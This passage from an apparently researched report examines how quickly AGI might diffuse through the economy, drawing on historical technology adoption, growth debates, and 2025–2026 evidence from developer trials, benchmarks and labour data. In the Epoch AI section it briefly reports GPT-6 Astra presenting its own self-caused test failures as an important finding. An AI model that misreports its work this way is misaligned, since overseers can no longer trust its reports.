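Other barriers depend on people who don't have to hurry. Sarma and colleagues list regulatory approval, liability, infrastructure, labour opposition and public resistance. An AGI could prepare a perfect application for a new medical device in an hour, but the regulator might still want to follow patients for two years. It could design a power line, but landowners could still challenge the plan in court. *AGI is not a milestone* emphasises complementary innovations, the inventions each industry needs before it can make good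 use of AI, and argues that these spread at the pace of people and societies. AGI could help invent them, but people would still have to test them in working organisations.

Suppose an organisation takes ten years to adopt a technology, with six spent on technical work and training and four spent waiting for approvals and construction. An AGI that did the technical work and training instantly would still leave the four-year wait. If potential output doubled every year, the organisation would then be using technology one-sixteenth as productive as the best available.

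An AGI also needs permission before it can help. It can't reorganise a hospital that refuses it access to patient records. Competition weakens this constraint in industries such as software or advertising, where one willing firm can take customers from the rest. Competition matters less where the government is the only provider or the law requires a human to make the decision. A cognitive-only AGI would therefore probably spread unevenly, reaching some industries within months while others waited for new laws.

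Sarma and colleagues doubt that gradual evidence will settle the dispute. Fast uptake of chatbots fits the view that barriers are low, while the lack of large economic effects fits both slow adoption and the early stage of a major change. People who expect AGI to deploy itself can also argue that today's systems are too weak to test the idea. Firms that adopt successive generations of AI would provide more direct evidence. If better systems greatly shortened the time between purchase and routine use, including in regulated industries, that would support the idea that AGI could overcome the barriers to its own adoption. If the time fell for software but not for hospitals and power companies, institutions would probably be the cause of the remaining delay.

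## How earlier technologies spread and what delayed them

Forecasts of how fast an economy could absorb AGI rely largely on comparisons with earlier technologies. Steam engines, electric motors and computers took decades to raise productivity substantially. Other changes took only months or a few years, and people disagree about which AGI would resemble.

### Electric motors in American factories

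Thomas Edison built power stations in New York and London in 1881, and electric motors were driving factory machinery about two years later, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* But in 1900 motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. The economic historian Paul David, who made this delay famous, compared it in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) with the computers of his day, which had spread widely without raising productivity much. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) puts electricity's share of factory power at just over 50 percent in 1919 and nearly 80 percent in 1929.

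The delay in benefiting from electric motors had a lot to do with factory buildings. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to the machines. Many owners who bought electric motors kept a similar arrangement, with each motor turning a shorter shaft for a group of machines. This saved some energy but changed little else. The larger gains came when every machine had its own motor. Machines no longer had to stand along a shaft, so owners could arrange them in the order of the production steps. The buildings could have a single storey and lighter walls, and workers could alter one department without stopping the others. Devine (1983) examined accounts by engineers and factory owners of the period, who thought better organisation mattered more than the energy saved.

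An owner usually needed a new factory to get these gains, and it rarely paid to abandon an old one that still worked. The new factories also required people who knew how to design them. *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023) quotes David's explanation that somebody had to work out the details for many kinds of factory in many places, which gradually trained architects and electrical engineers. The real price of electricity also fell sharply only after about 1914, when large regional power companies, by then largely free of town government control, replaced small generators inside factories.

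Once these changes came together, total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929, after about three decades of growth below 1 percent a year. The improvement reached 13 of the 14 main branches of industry. David and Wright credit other causes besides electricity. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and real hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70 percent higher after 1920 than ten years earlier. Employers hired more carefully and kept their workers longer. Investment was also strong, so firms were building new factories anyway.

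Even during this surge, total factor productivity across the private economy rose only 22 percent in ten years, or about 2 percent a year. The technology changed nearly every branch of manufacturing but did not produce anything close to explosive growth.

An insurer that gives its clerks a chatbot is like the factory owner who attached an electric motor to an old shaft. It would gain more by redesigning the whole claims process around AI, but would have to replace procedures that still work. Changing software is usually easier than building a factory, so the electric motor may be a better guide to why adoption is delayed than to how long the delay would last.

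### Steam engines and computers

Steam took even longer. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but by 1830 steam supplied no more power in Britain than water did. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated how much steam engines and railways added to British labour productivity growth, and compared this with figures for computers and telecommunications in the United States.

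| Technology | Period | Contribution to labour productivity growth (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| | 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| | 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| | 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
| Computers and telecommunications, US | 1974–1990 | 0.68 |
| | 1991–1995 | 0.87 |
| | 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

Crafts estimates that steam took about 80 years from its invention to have its main effect on growth, and electricity about 40. But much of the steam lag was spent improving the engine. A horsepower of steam cost a Lancashire textile mill about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, and water power was still cheaper for many purposes. The cost fell to £8 by 1870 and £4 by 1910, as engineers learned to build boilers that could stand higher pressure. The high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century needed less than half as much coal as Watt's for the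 same power.

This matters for AGI because anyone whose forecast starts from AGI's arrival has already assumed that the machine can do the work. Firms would still have good reason to wait if AGI were at first as expensive as early steam power. If it were cheap from the start, there would be no equivalent of steam's slow first sixty years.

The economist Robert Solow said in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Crafts thinks people expected too much too soon. By his figures, computers and telecommunications were already adding more to growth in the 1970s and 1980s than steam ever had, although part of the difference comes from how American statisticians adjust for the quality of computers. In 1996–2001, computers and telecommunications accounted for about three quarters of American labour productivity growth, which was 2.4 percent a year.

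But total growth was only about one percentage point higher than in 1974–1990. Crafts warns that such figures don't show how much slower growth would have been without computers, because firms might have invested in something else. A new technology can account for most of an economy's growth without making that growth much faster than before, if improvements to older technologies are running out at the same time.

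### Adoption lags in many countries

A larger study, Comin and Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2008), covers 15 technologies in 166 countries. They could not directly observe when each country started using a technology, so they inferred it from how use grew. Use tends to rise steeply at first and then more slowly, so a steep curve suggests a recent start. For steam and motor ships, which they date from 1788, they estimate that the United States started in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959.

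The average lag between a technology's invention and its adoption was 47 years, but it has shrunk steadily. On average, countries took 4.3 fewer years to adopt a technology for each decade later it was invented. This trend runs through all two centuries of the data, so it started long before digital technology.

The World Intellectual Property Organization has extended this work to 31 technologies, including mobile networks and renewable energy. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo report an average lag of 41 years in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, but the lag varies enormously between technologies.

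| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 years |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

These lags depend heavily on what counts as invention and what counts as adoption. Fink and colleagues date solar power from the first silicon cell and electric cars from a General Motors prototype, which lengthens both lags because neither technology was a practical product for decades. The short lag for 4G is based on the number of people within range of a 4G network, so it measures how quickly companies built masts and leaves out the time businesses took to reorganise around mobile internet.

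A country can also adopt a technology long before using it widely. Fink and colleagues find that developing economies use the technologies they have adopted about 53 percent as intensively as advanced economies do. For cars, the figure is about 24 percent.

Fink and colleagues' data are too crude to show whether AGI would take two years or fifteen to spread. In advanced economies, the lags in their data shrink by about 0.7 percent for each later year of invention. Extending that trend implies a lag of about ten years for a technology invented in 2026, but the same calculation gives less than eight years for developing economies, which would mean that poor countries adopt it before rich ones. The data are still good evidence against assuming that AGI must take forty years to spread because older technologies did.

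### Cases of very fast change

Chatbots spread faster than any of these technologies. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users about two months after OpenAI released it in November 2022. People could try it free on phones and computers they already owned, and it relied on an internet built through decades of earlier investment. Its spread shows that people will pick up a useful AI product almost at once. But trying a chatbot requires no change to an organisation, so this is weak evidence of how soon a hospital would reorganise around AI. In the Anthropic Institute's scenarios, described in the previous section, AI is actually used in mid-2026 for only 10 percent of the work it could affect.

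The Second World War is a better test of how fast physical industry can change. In early 1942 the US government stopped civilian car production, and car companies made aircraft, tanks and engines instead. American factories built about 6,000 aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944. By official estimates, the American economy grew 17 to 19 percent a year from 1941 to 1943, which is more than half the rate that counts as explosive.

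So a rich country can rebuild much of its industry within about two years. But the government bought nearly everything the new factories made and decided who received scarce materials. The economy also grew by employing millions of people who had been unemployed or outside the workforce, which it could do only once. Most of the products were types that engineers already knew how to make. The growth ended with the war. A government that treated AGI as an emergency might achieve something similar, but private firms that had to find customers and raise money would probably move more slowly.

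Fast growth lasted much longer in East Asia. Income per person in Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan grew by about 6 percent a year from 1960 to 1995, which made people nearly eight times richer. Comin and Hobijn find that these economies had been slow to adopt technologies invented before 1950 but adopted later ones about as quickly as rich countries did. Their experience suggests that a society can absorb change, including new industries, cities and kinds of work, at three times the American pace for a generation.

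They could copy foreign companies, which had already found out which machines worked and how to organise a factory. A rich country with AGI would have no such example to follow, although AGI might itself produce detailed designs and instructions. Even so, 6 percent growth is far below 30 percent.

### Extrapolating from long-run growth

Growth has sped up before. Average income in the United States is about 100 times the minimum that people need to survive. If income had always grown by 2 percent a year, Americans would have been at that minimum about 230 years ago, and earlier generations would have starved. Growth must therefore have been much slower for most of history.

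In a 2021 report, Tom Davidson argued that explosive growth is less outlandish than it sounds because growth has already risen tenfold, from 0.3 percent a year to 3 percent, and might rise tenfold again, to 30 percent. The economist Benjamin Jones, in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, objects that this ratio depends on the early growth rate, which nobody knows well. If early growth was 0.03 percent, the rise was a hundredfold, and by the same reasoning there would be a precedent for growth of 300 percent a year. If early growth was zero, the ratio is infinite. He says the evidence firmly supports a rise of about three percentage points, and growth has never risen by anything close to thirty.

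Davidson replies by imagining an economist in 1600 who knows that growth has risen from 0.03 to 0.3 percent. Using Benjamin Jones's method, this economist would conclude that growth could rise by another 0.3 points and would dismiss 3 percent as absurd. Davidson thinks the argument shows only that nobody should rule out 30 percent growth because it sounds crazy, not that it is possible. He also suggests counting only growth rates that lasted while the world economy doubled several times, which would exclude very low starting rates.

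The ratio and the difference may not hold in future, and people extrapolating from past trends have both overestimated and underestimated later change. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how, in the 1900s, the historian Henry Adams used the growth of coal mining to predict that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. A century later, the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted an S-shaped curve to internet use in the United States and expected it to level off at around 72 percent of people, but it is now above 90 percent.

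The reason growth sped up is more informative than the size of the increase. If the cause was the feedback loop between population and ideas in Kremer's model, AGI could restart it. If growth was nearly flat until a single jump in the nineteenth century, the cause may have been a change in institutions that AGI would not repeat. Long-run history is therefore evidence for explosive growth only to the extent that it supports the growth models in which AGI replaces labour. The oldest data are too poor to show which explanation is right.

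Benjamin Jones and Davidson disagree less about how long very fast growth could last. At 30 percent a year, income would rise about 700-fold in 25 years, which Jones finds hard to imagine. He considers a shorter burst, such as a decade, more plausible. Davidson notes that ten years at that rate would require roughly as much progress as the last hundred years, and agrees that longer periods are less likely.

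Davidson also suggests a route that needs little new technology. Some people already consume more than $1 million worth of goods and services a year. If everyone did, world output per person would be about 100 times higher, and reaching that level in 18 years would take growth of about 30 percent a year. Benjamin Jones points out that most people live in countries that do not fully use existing technology. Economists usually blame corruption, conflict and weak property rights, and he sees no explanation of how AI would fix them. Davidson answers that these countries also lack skilled workers, which AGI could supply. Both explanations could be true, but AGI would clearly solve only the shortage of skills.

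### Whether AGI would spread like other technologies

In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor apply the history of diffusion to AGI. They expect its economic effects to take decades even if AI capabilities improve quickly, an argument they develop further in *AI as Normal Technology*. Companies must first turn a general ability into useful products. Workers have to learn to use them, organisations have to change how they operate, and governments have to adapt the law. Much of this has to happen separately in each industry, because a system that writes good first drafts may still be useless where mistakes have serious consequences.

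They also argue that an invention may not change an economy that is not ready for it. If steam power had been enough for an industrial revolution, they write, the Roman Empire would have had one. Even during the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3 percent, and the period was special because that growth continued for decades. They think today's laws and institutions already prevent simpler kinds of growth, such as building more public infrastructure, and would have to change far more for the economy to make full use of AGI.

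Narayanan and Kapoor are less certain about AI research. They accept that AI might improve itself without limit, and that this could have some sudden effects even if most of the economy adopted AI slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, they and Rishi Bommasani call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving rapidly. They take the automation of AI research seriously but still expect human and organisational change to determine how fast the transformation happens.

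The main reply is that earlier technologies could not act as workers. In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate with Clancy, Tamay Besiroglu says this is why electricity, modern chemistry and computers left American growth at about 2 percent a year. Each automated small parts of production and required expensive changes elsewhere, whereas AI that could do whatever a person can might take over many tasks at once.

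The economist Matt Clancy is not convinced that past automation was so different from what AGI would bring. Machines replaced dockworkers, assembly-line workers and people who did calculations by hand. In each case firms could build as many machines as they wanted, and the displaced workers could move to other jobs. Clancy describes a simple model in which machines take over 1 percent of research tasks each year. This frees people to work on the remaining tasks, but new ideas also become 1 percent harder to find, so growth stays the same. In this model growth explodes only if automation becomes much faster or reaches every task.

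Besiroglu accepts that condition and expects AI to meet it, because investment can buy more computing power much faster than it can train more engineers. Clancy expects automation to be slowed by the sheer number of small obstacles, though no single one is decisive. If the knowledge needed for a job exists only in the workplace, a robot might have to learn it at the speed of a human apprentice. Crops take time to grow, and builders need planning permission. Besiroglu replies that an economy with abundant AI could run many experiments at once, such as launching dozens of rocket designs together instead of one a year.

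Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65 percent if AI can do the vast majority of human tasks, while Clancy put it at 10 to 20 percent. By the end, Besiroglu thought anything from 25 to 75 percent was reasonable.

AGI could supply much of the expertise that firms had to wait for when they adopted electricity in the 1900s, but it would help least with the power stations, buildings and machines that they must still pay for and build. If AGI can do only cognitive work, the case for expecting similar delays is therefore stronger for construction and manufacturing than for office work.

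### Delay by choice

People can also delay a technology deliberately. Benjamin Jones expects the owners of old equipment and people whose skills it threatens to resist, as airlines and pilots might if somebody invented a much faster way to travel. He thinks public employees would be especially hard to replace because many belong to powerful unions. Governments already struggle to deal with displaced workers at ordinary rates of growth.

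Nuclear power is a clear example of lasting restraint. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, while neighbouring France still gets most of its electricity from nuclear power. Competition with France did not force Germany to keep its reactors, partly because Germany could produce electricity in other ways. Erdil and Besiroglu think controls on AGI would work more like controls on nuclear weapons, which have slowed their spread without stopping it. No other technology could replace AGI, and it would bring military as well as economic advantages, so a country that gave it up would lose far more than Germany did by giving up nuclear power.

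They also cite Britain's attempt to keep the machines of the Industrial Revolution to itself. From the 1780s to the 1840s it restricted the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but people smuggled out machines and blueprints, and Parliament repealed the bans. This is good evidence that a country cannot easily keep a valuable technology from its rivals, but weaker evidence about whether it can limit the technology at home, which Britain was not trying to do.

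Falling costs would make some rules harder to enforce. Besiroglu says the cost of training a given AI system falls by about 60 percent a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $10,000 in ten years, and a government could hardly monitor everyone able to afford it. But automating an economy would take a huge number of copies of an AGI, and these would need large data centres and a lot of electricity, which governments can easily detect. Governments might therefore be able to limit how widely firms use AGI long after losing control of who can build it.

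Local voters have begun to use this kind of leverage. Political Wire reported in November 2026 that Americans had sided against data centres in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted in ten states. Such votes can raise costs and delay particular projects. Companies can build elsewhere as long as enough places welcome them, but national limits would be much harder to avoid.

Firms can have their own reasons for caution. Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to avoid using AI without adequate oversight, and say this has happened with driverless cars. In October 2023 California suspended the permits of Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. General Motors stopped funding the service the following year. Its competitor Waymo kept expanding, so the accident damaged Cruise much more than it damaged the technology.

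AI developers may also decide not to release a system. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees thought the strongest could not be released safely. Other companies cannot use a withheld model. But if the developer still uses it for research, the feedback loop in AI development can continue, and the gap between what AI can do and what the economy uses widens.

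### Competition between firms and states

Davidson thinks political resistance could delay explosive growth considerably but not prevent it permanently. He argues that if one region allowed AI and robots to automate its economy, other regions would probably copy it, or that region would eventually produce most of the world's output.

If the region started with 2 percent of world output and grew by 30 percent a year while everywhere else grew by 3 percent, it would take about 17 years to produce half of world output. If it started with 5 percent, it would take between 12 and 13 years. Other countries would probably react well before then, either by relaxing their own rules or by refusing to sell it chips, machines and raw materials. A small region would depend heavily on such imports, so it might not be able to keep growing at 30 percent alone. Other countries would find it much harder to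 stop a country as large as the United States or China.

Whoever invents a technology first doesn't always gain the most from it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that knowledge about AI spreads between countries too quickly for any of them to keep a long lead, and that a country gains more from using AI well than from building AGI first. In 2025 they judged that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones in AI models, but that China was much further behind in cloud computing and workforce training. If they are right, a government could slow the race to build more powerful AI without necessarily giving up most of the economic benefits. It would still be under pressure to remove obstacles to adoption.

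Beliefs about AGI can add to this pressure. Fisher and Severini point out that people who consider a transformation inevitable have a reason to try to achieve it first. A government that expects its rivals to go ahead regardless will see little point in waiting, and its haste gives those rivals a reason to hurry. An agreement between the leading countries could weaken this effect if each could check that the others were complying.

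AGI could also change who has the power to delay it. Workers can strike and voters can remove governments, but Besiroglu warns that people would lose much of their bargaining power if their labour lost most of its value. Companies could put data centres far from cities, and governments could use AI to suppress protests. Clancy replies that AI would already have to be very powerful to have these effects. Public opposition would therefore probably have the most influence early on, while companies still needed workers, permits and public support to build the data centres and factories that later growth would depend on.

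## What trials and economic data show about AI at work

Current AI is not yet AGI, but it can already write software and draft contracts. Researchers can therefore study how firms respond to machines that do mental work without having to rely on older technologies such as electric motors. They can measure how much time AI saves and check whether jobs and output change where people use it.

### Trials with software developers

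Programmers were among the first to use AI heavily, so large gains should appear early in their work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial run for METR with 16 developers who knew their projects well. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and were allowed to use AI on a randomly chosen subset. They expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, but tasks took 19 percent longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster.

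The developers were experts working on familiar code with the tools of early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about beginners or newer AI. Their mistake about their own speed will stay relevant for longer, because much of the evidence on AI at work comes from asking people how much it helps them.

In August 2025 METR started a larger trial with newer tools. It covered 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks.

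| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Original developers who returned | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Newly recruited developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, and METR (2026) considers the results unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, although a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged people. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants kept some tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it.

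Leaving out a few such tasks can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take two hours with or without AI, and a tenth that takes two hours with AI and twenty without. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, or 47 percent. If the developer submits only the first nine, the trial will show no effect. METR thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but regards its data as very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

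Surveys suggest larger gains. In a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Value can rise less than speed because people often use AI for work they would otherwise not have bothered to do. Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026. But March 2025 falls within the period when developers in the original trial felt faster but were actually slower, so the upward trend is more believable than the figures themselves.

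### Projects that AI completes alone

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can do freelance work by itself, which trials of AI assistance cannot show. It uses 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000, or about 25 hours and $580 per project. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a professional's and decide whether a paying client would accept it.

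The best agent completed 2.5 percent of the projects to that standard when the index came out in October 2025. In the original results, evaluators most often rejected work because it was poor or incomplete. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives later scores of 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5, 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, so the best current system may well score higher.

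Even a 15.8 percent success rate saves little time if somebody has to check every attempt. Suppose checking takes two hours and a person redoes each failed project from scratch, which takes 25 hours. With a success rate of 2.5 percent, the average project takes 26.4 hours, more than the 25 it would take without AI. At 15.8 percent it takes about 23 hours, and at 80 percent only seven. A client might therefore use AI for almost nothing at 2.5 percent and for almost everything at 80 percent. Parts of a failed attempt are often usable, so AI would start saving time at a lower success rate than in this example.

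Epoch AI has also tested AI on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models regular tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results as they would an employee's. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria on average. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised all of this work had an employee submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of its test runs could not return an answer, then reported the failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

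In November 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65 percent, while Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of test results. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Models tended to stick with their first attempt and to favour their own output over better work by people, so letting them check their own work is risky.

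These are the tasks of one small research organisation, and other employers might accept rougher work. Epoch AI has dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. Hong and colleagues expect the same to happen with more tasks as models pass the standard, and think this pattern helps explain why economic effects have lagged behind test scores.

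### From tasks to jobs

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, review the Remote Labor Index and two similar tests, and argue that even very high scores would not mean that AI could take over whole professions. The tasks in these tests come with clear instructions and all the necessary files. An architect also has to find out what the client wants, notice that the site floods, and deal with the builder when the plan is too expensive. AI may eventually do these things too, but these tests cannot show when, because they leave that work out.

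Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar gap in the company's own research, where Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is much worse at choosing which goals to pursue.

Anthropic is also an unusual case of what happens to jobs when AI does many of the tasks. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 AI agents directed by employees were working about six hours for every hour the employees worked. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* lists how output per employee changed in the five months to May.

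| Output per employee | May 2026 (December 2025 = 1) |
|---|---|
| Code changes per engineer | 5.1 |
| Data queries per scientist | 3.1 |
| Contracts per legal employee | 3.1 |
| Deals per salesperson | 1.7 |
| Hires per recruiter | 1.4 |
| Invoices per accounts employee | 1.4 |

These figures measure quantity, not value. An engineer who makes five times as many code changes has not necessarily produced five times as much useful software. Salespeople probably closed more deals partly because demand for Anthropic's products was rising. The researchers also compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who did not, and found that the adopters' code output rose sharply. But the engineers chose whether to use the agents, so those with the most suitable work may have adopted them first. Anthropic also has a financial interest in the results because it sells the product it is evaluating.

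Human attention soon became the bottleneck. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so staff have started building tools to monitor them. Catalini and colleagues predicted this shortage of human checking, although Anthropic has evidently found ways to check less.

Anthropic's technical workforce continued to grow, but Financial Express reports that junior employees fell from 27 percent of technical hires to 9 percent. About a third of machine learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they were hiring less because of AI. A company with rapidly growing sales can use extra output per person to expand, but one with flat demand might have cut staff instead.

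### How many people and firms use AI

According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did, with almost 53 percent of people using it within three years of its mass-market launch.

Firms have been slower to adopt AI. In the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, a little under 4 percent of firms said in autumn 2023 that they used AI to produce goods or services. By autumn 2025 the share was around 10 percent. The bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function, which explains part of the rise to about 18 percent around the start of 2026.

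The survey gives a firm with three employees the same weight as one with 30,000. Large firms are more likely to use AI, so more than 18 percent of workers are at firms that use it. But a firm counts as a user whether it has rebuilt its operations around AI or has one employee who drafts emails with it. Adoption in this sense could therefore reach 100 percent without much change in how people work.

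GDP does not include some of the benefit. Stanford HAI estimates that by early 2026 Americans were getting $172 billion a year of value from generative AI beyond what they paid for it. That is roughly half a percent of US GDP, substantial for such a new product but far from transformative.

### Young workers and Danish payrolls

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen studied AI's effect on jobs using records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do. After ChatGPT appeared, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13 percent relative to the least exposed. An update later that year put the decline at 16 percent. Employment of older workers in the same occupations did not fall. The decline was concentrated in occupations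 where people use AI more to automate tasks than to help with them.

One possible explanation is that AI can replace what young workers learned from books more easily than what older workers learned on the job. But the cause could also be that technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, or that interest rates rose sharply in 2022. The study partly accounts for these possibilities by comparing workers within the same firm, since a firm with falling sales would probably cut both jobs that are exposed to AI and jobs that are not. The comparison cannot rule out other changes that particularly affected young programmers.

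For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in Denmark in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including teachers, accountants and programmers, and linked their answers to government data on pay and hours. AI users reported saving about 3 percent of their working time, or roughly an hour a week. The study found no effect on earnings or hours, and its estimates rule out average effects of more than about 1 percent.

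The two results are compatible. A firm that stops hiring juniors can leave the pay and hours of its existing staff unchanged, and an average across all ages would barely change. The Danish data end in 2024 and the American data in 2025. At Anthropic, AI agents first worked more hours than people in March 2026, so neither study covers a period when agents did a large share of anyone's work.

Layoffs are a more visible but less reliable measure, because companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway and do not have to announce it when they leave a vacancy unfilled. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count by the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas, in which companies attributed more than 100,000 American job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026. American employers lay off or dismiss about 1.7 million people in a normal month, so this is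 about 1 percent of the six-month total. Fortune reported in December 2026 that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI since May 2023, but also estimated that construction work linked to data centres was 319,000 jobs above its earlier trend.

### The American economy in late 2026

US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to HRD America, although hiring had stalled and the number of jobs fell by 6,000. That rate is much closer to the Anthropic Institute's modest scenario for 2030 than to its extreme one.

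Axios reported in November that the US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter, and that AI investment was one reason the government had raised its estimate. But building data centres adds to GDP whether or not anyone later finds a profitable use for them. If AI were already making workers across the economy much more productive, output per hour should be rising unusually fast. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, it rose 2.1 percent over the year, which is at the low end of the range of annual growth over the past two years.

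Labour's share of income may be a more worrying sign. Employee pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and the International Business Times reported that 2026 was on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Automation would lower this share, but other things do too. Buying a great many AI chips lowers it even if they displace no workers, because gross income includes an allowance for equipment that wears out, and the chips lose their value within a few years.

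### Mathematics and very large software projects

AI's abilities have advanced much further in the same period. In November 2026 Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked version of the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

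Programmers have used AI for projects that few companies would previously have attempted. Jarred Sumner described in July 2026 how his team moved Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, to a different programming language. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and the move took 11 days with one engineer supervising Claude. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of new code in about three and a half months. According to the newsletter Engineer's Codex, one engineer did most of this work with support from a team, and estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two. The AI used for the rebuild cost about $120,000.

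It is harder to tell how typical such productivity is. Epoch AI looked for days on which one contributor's changes to the public code of OpenAI's programming agent Codex would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. Such days are a small but growing share of the total. Three AI models estimated the times, and their estimates could all be wrong in the same direction.

Formal proofs and software rewrites are easier to check than most work. A computer can check every line of a formal proof. Programmers translating existing software can use the old version as an exact specification and run both versions on the same tests. A hospital that reorganises its wards has no such reference, and may not learn for months whether patients are better off.

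Even very large gains in fields such as mathematics and software would barely change GDP. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis has no market price. Jones and Tonetti's formula implies that even unlimited software output would not raise GDP much, because software is a small part of the economy. So programmers' gains could be real even though the productivity figures are low.

### Modest effects or early ones

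People who expect AI's effects to stay modest can point out that unemployment and productivity growth remain close to normal after three years of rapid AI progress. In their November 2026 essay, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified work and on open-ended work. Most jobs consist largely of open-ended work, so if the gap persists, they could change gradually even as AI continues to solve famous problems.

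Those who think the effects are only beginning reply that the official data describe older systems. Agents able to finish a day's work alone are very recent, and firms have had little time to reorganise around them. Low success rates can also rise quickly. On the Remote Labor Index, the odds of success (successes divided by failures) became about seven times higher between the first results and Fable 5. Another increase of the same size would bring the success rate to about 58 percent, but it isn't guaranteed, because the remaining projects are harder.

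The economic totals for 2026 would look much the same whether AI is about to improve or about to get stuck, because an AI that fails most of its unsupervised projects should have little effect on the whole economy. Places where AI is already good enough to use heavily provide more informative evidence. Anthropic's experience partly supports both sides, because output per person rose several-fold within months, but people remained necessary and soon became the limiting factor.

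### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence on whether the research feedback loop has begun. METR staff had access to Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times.

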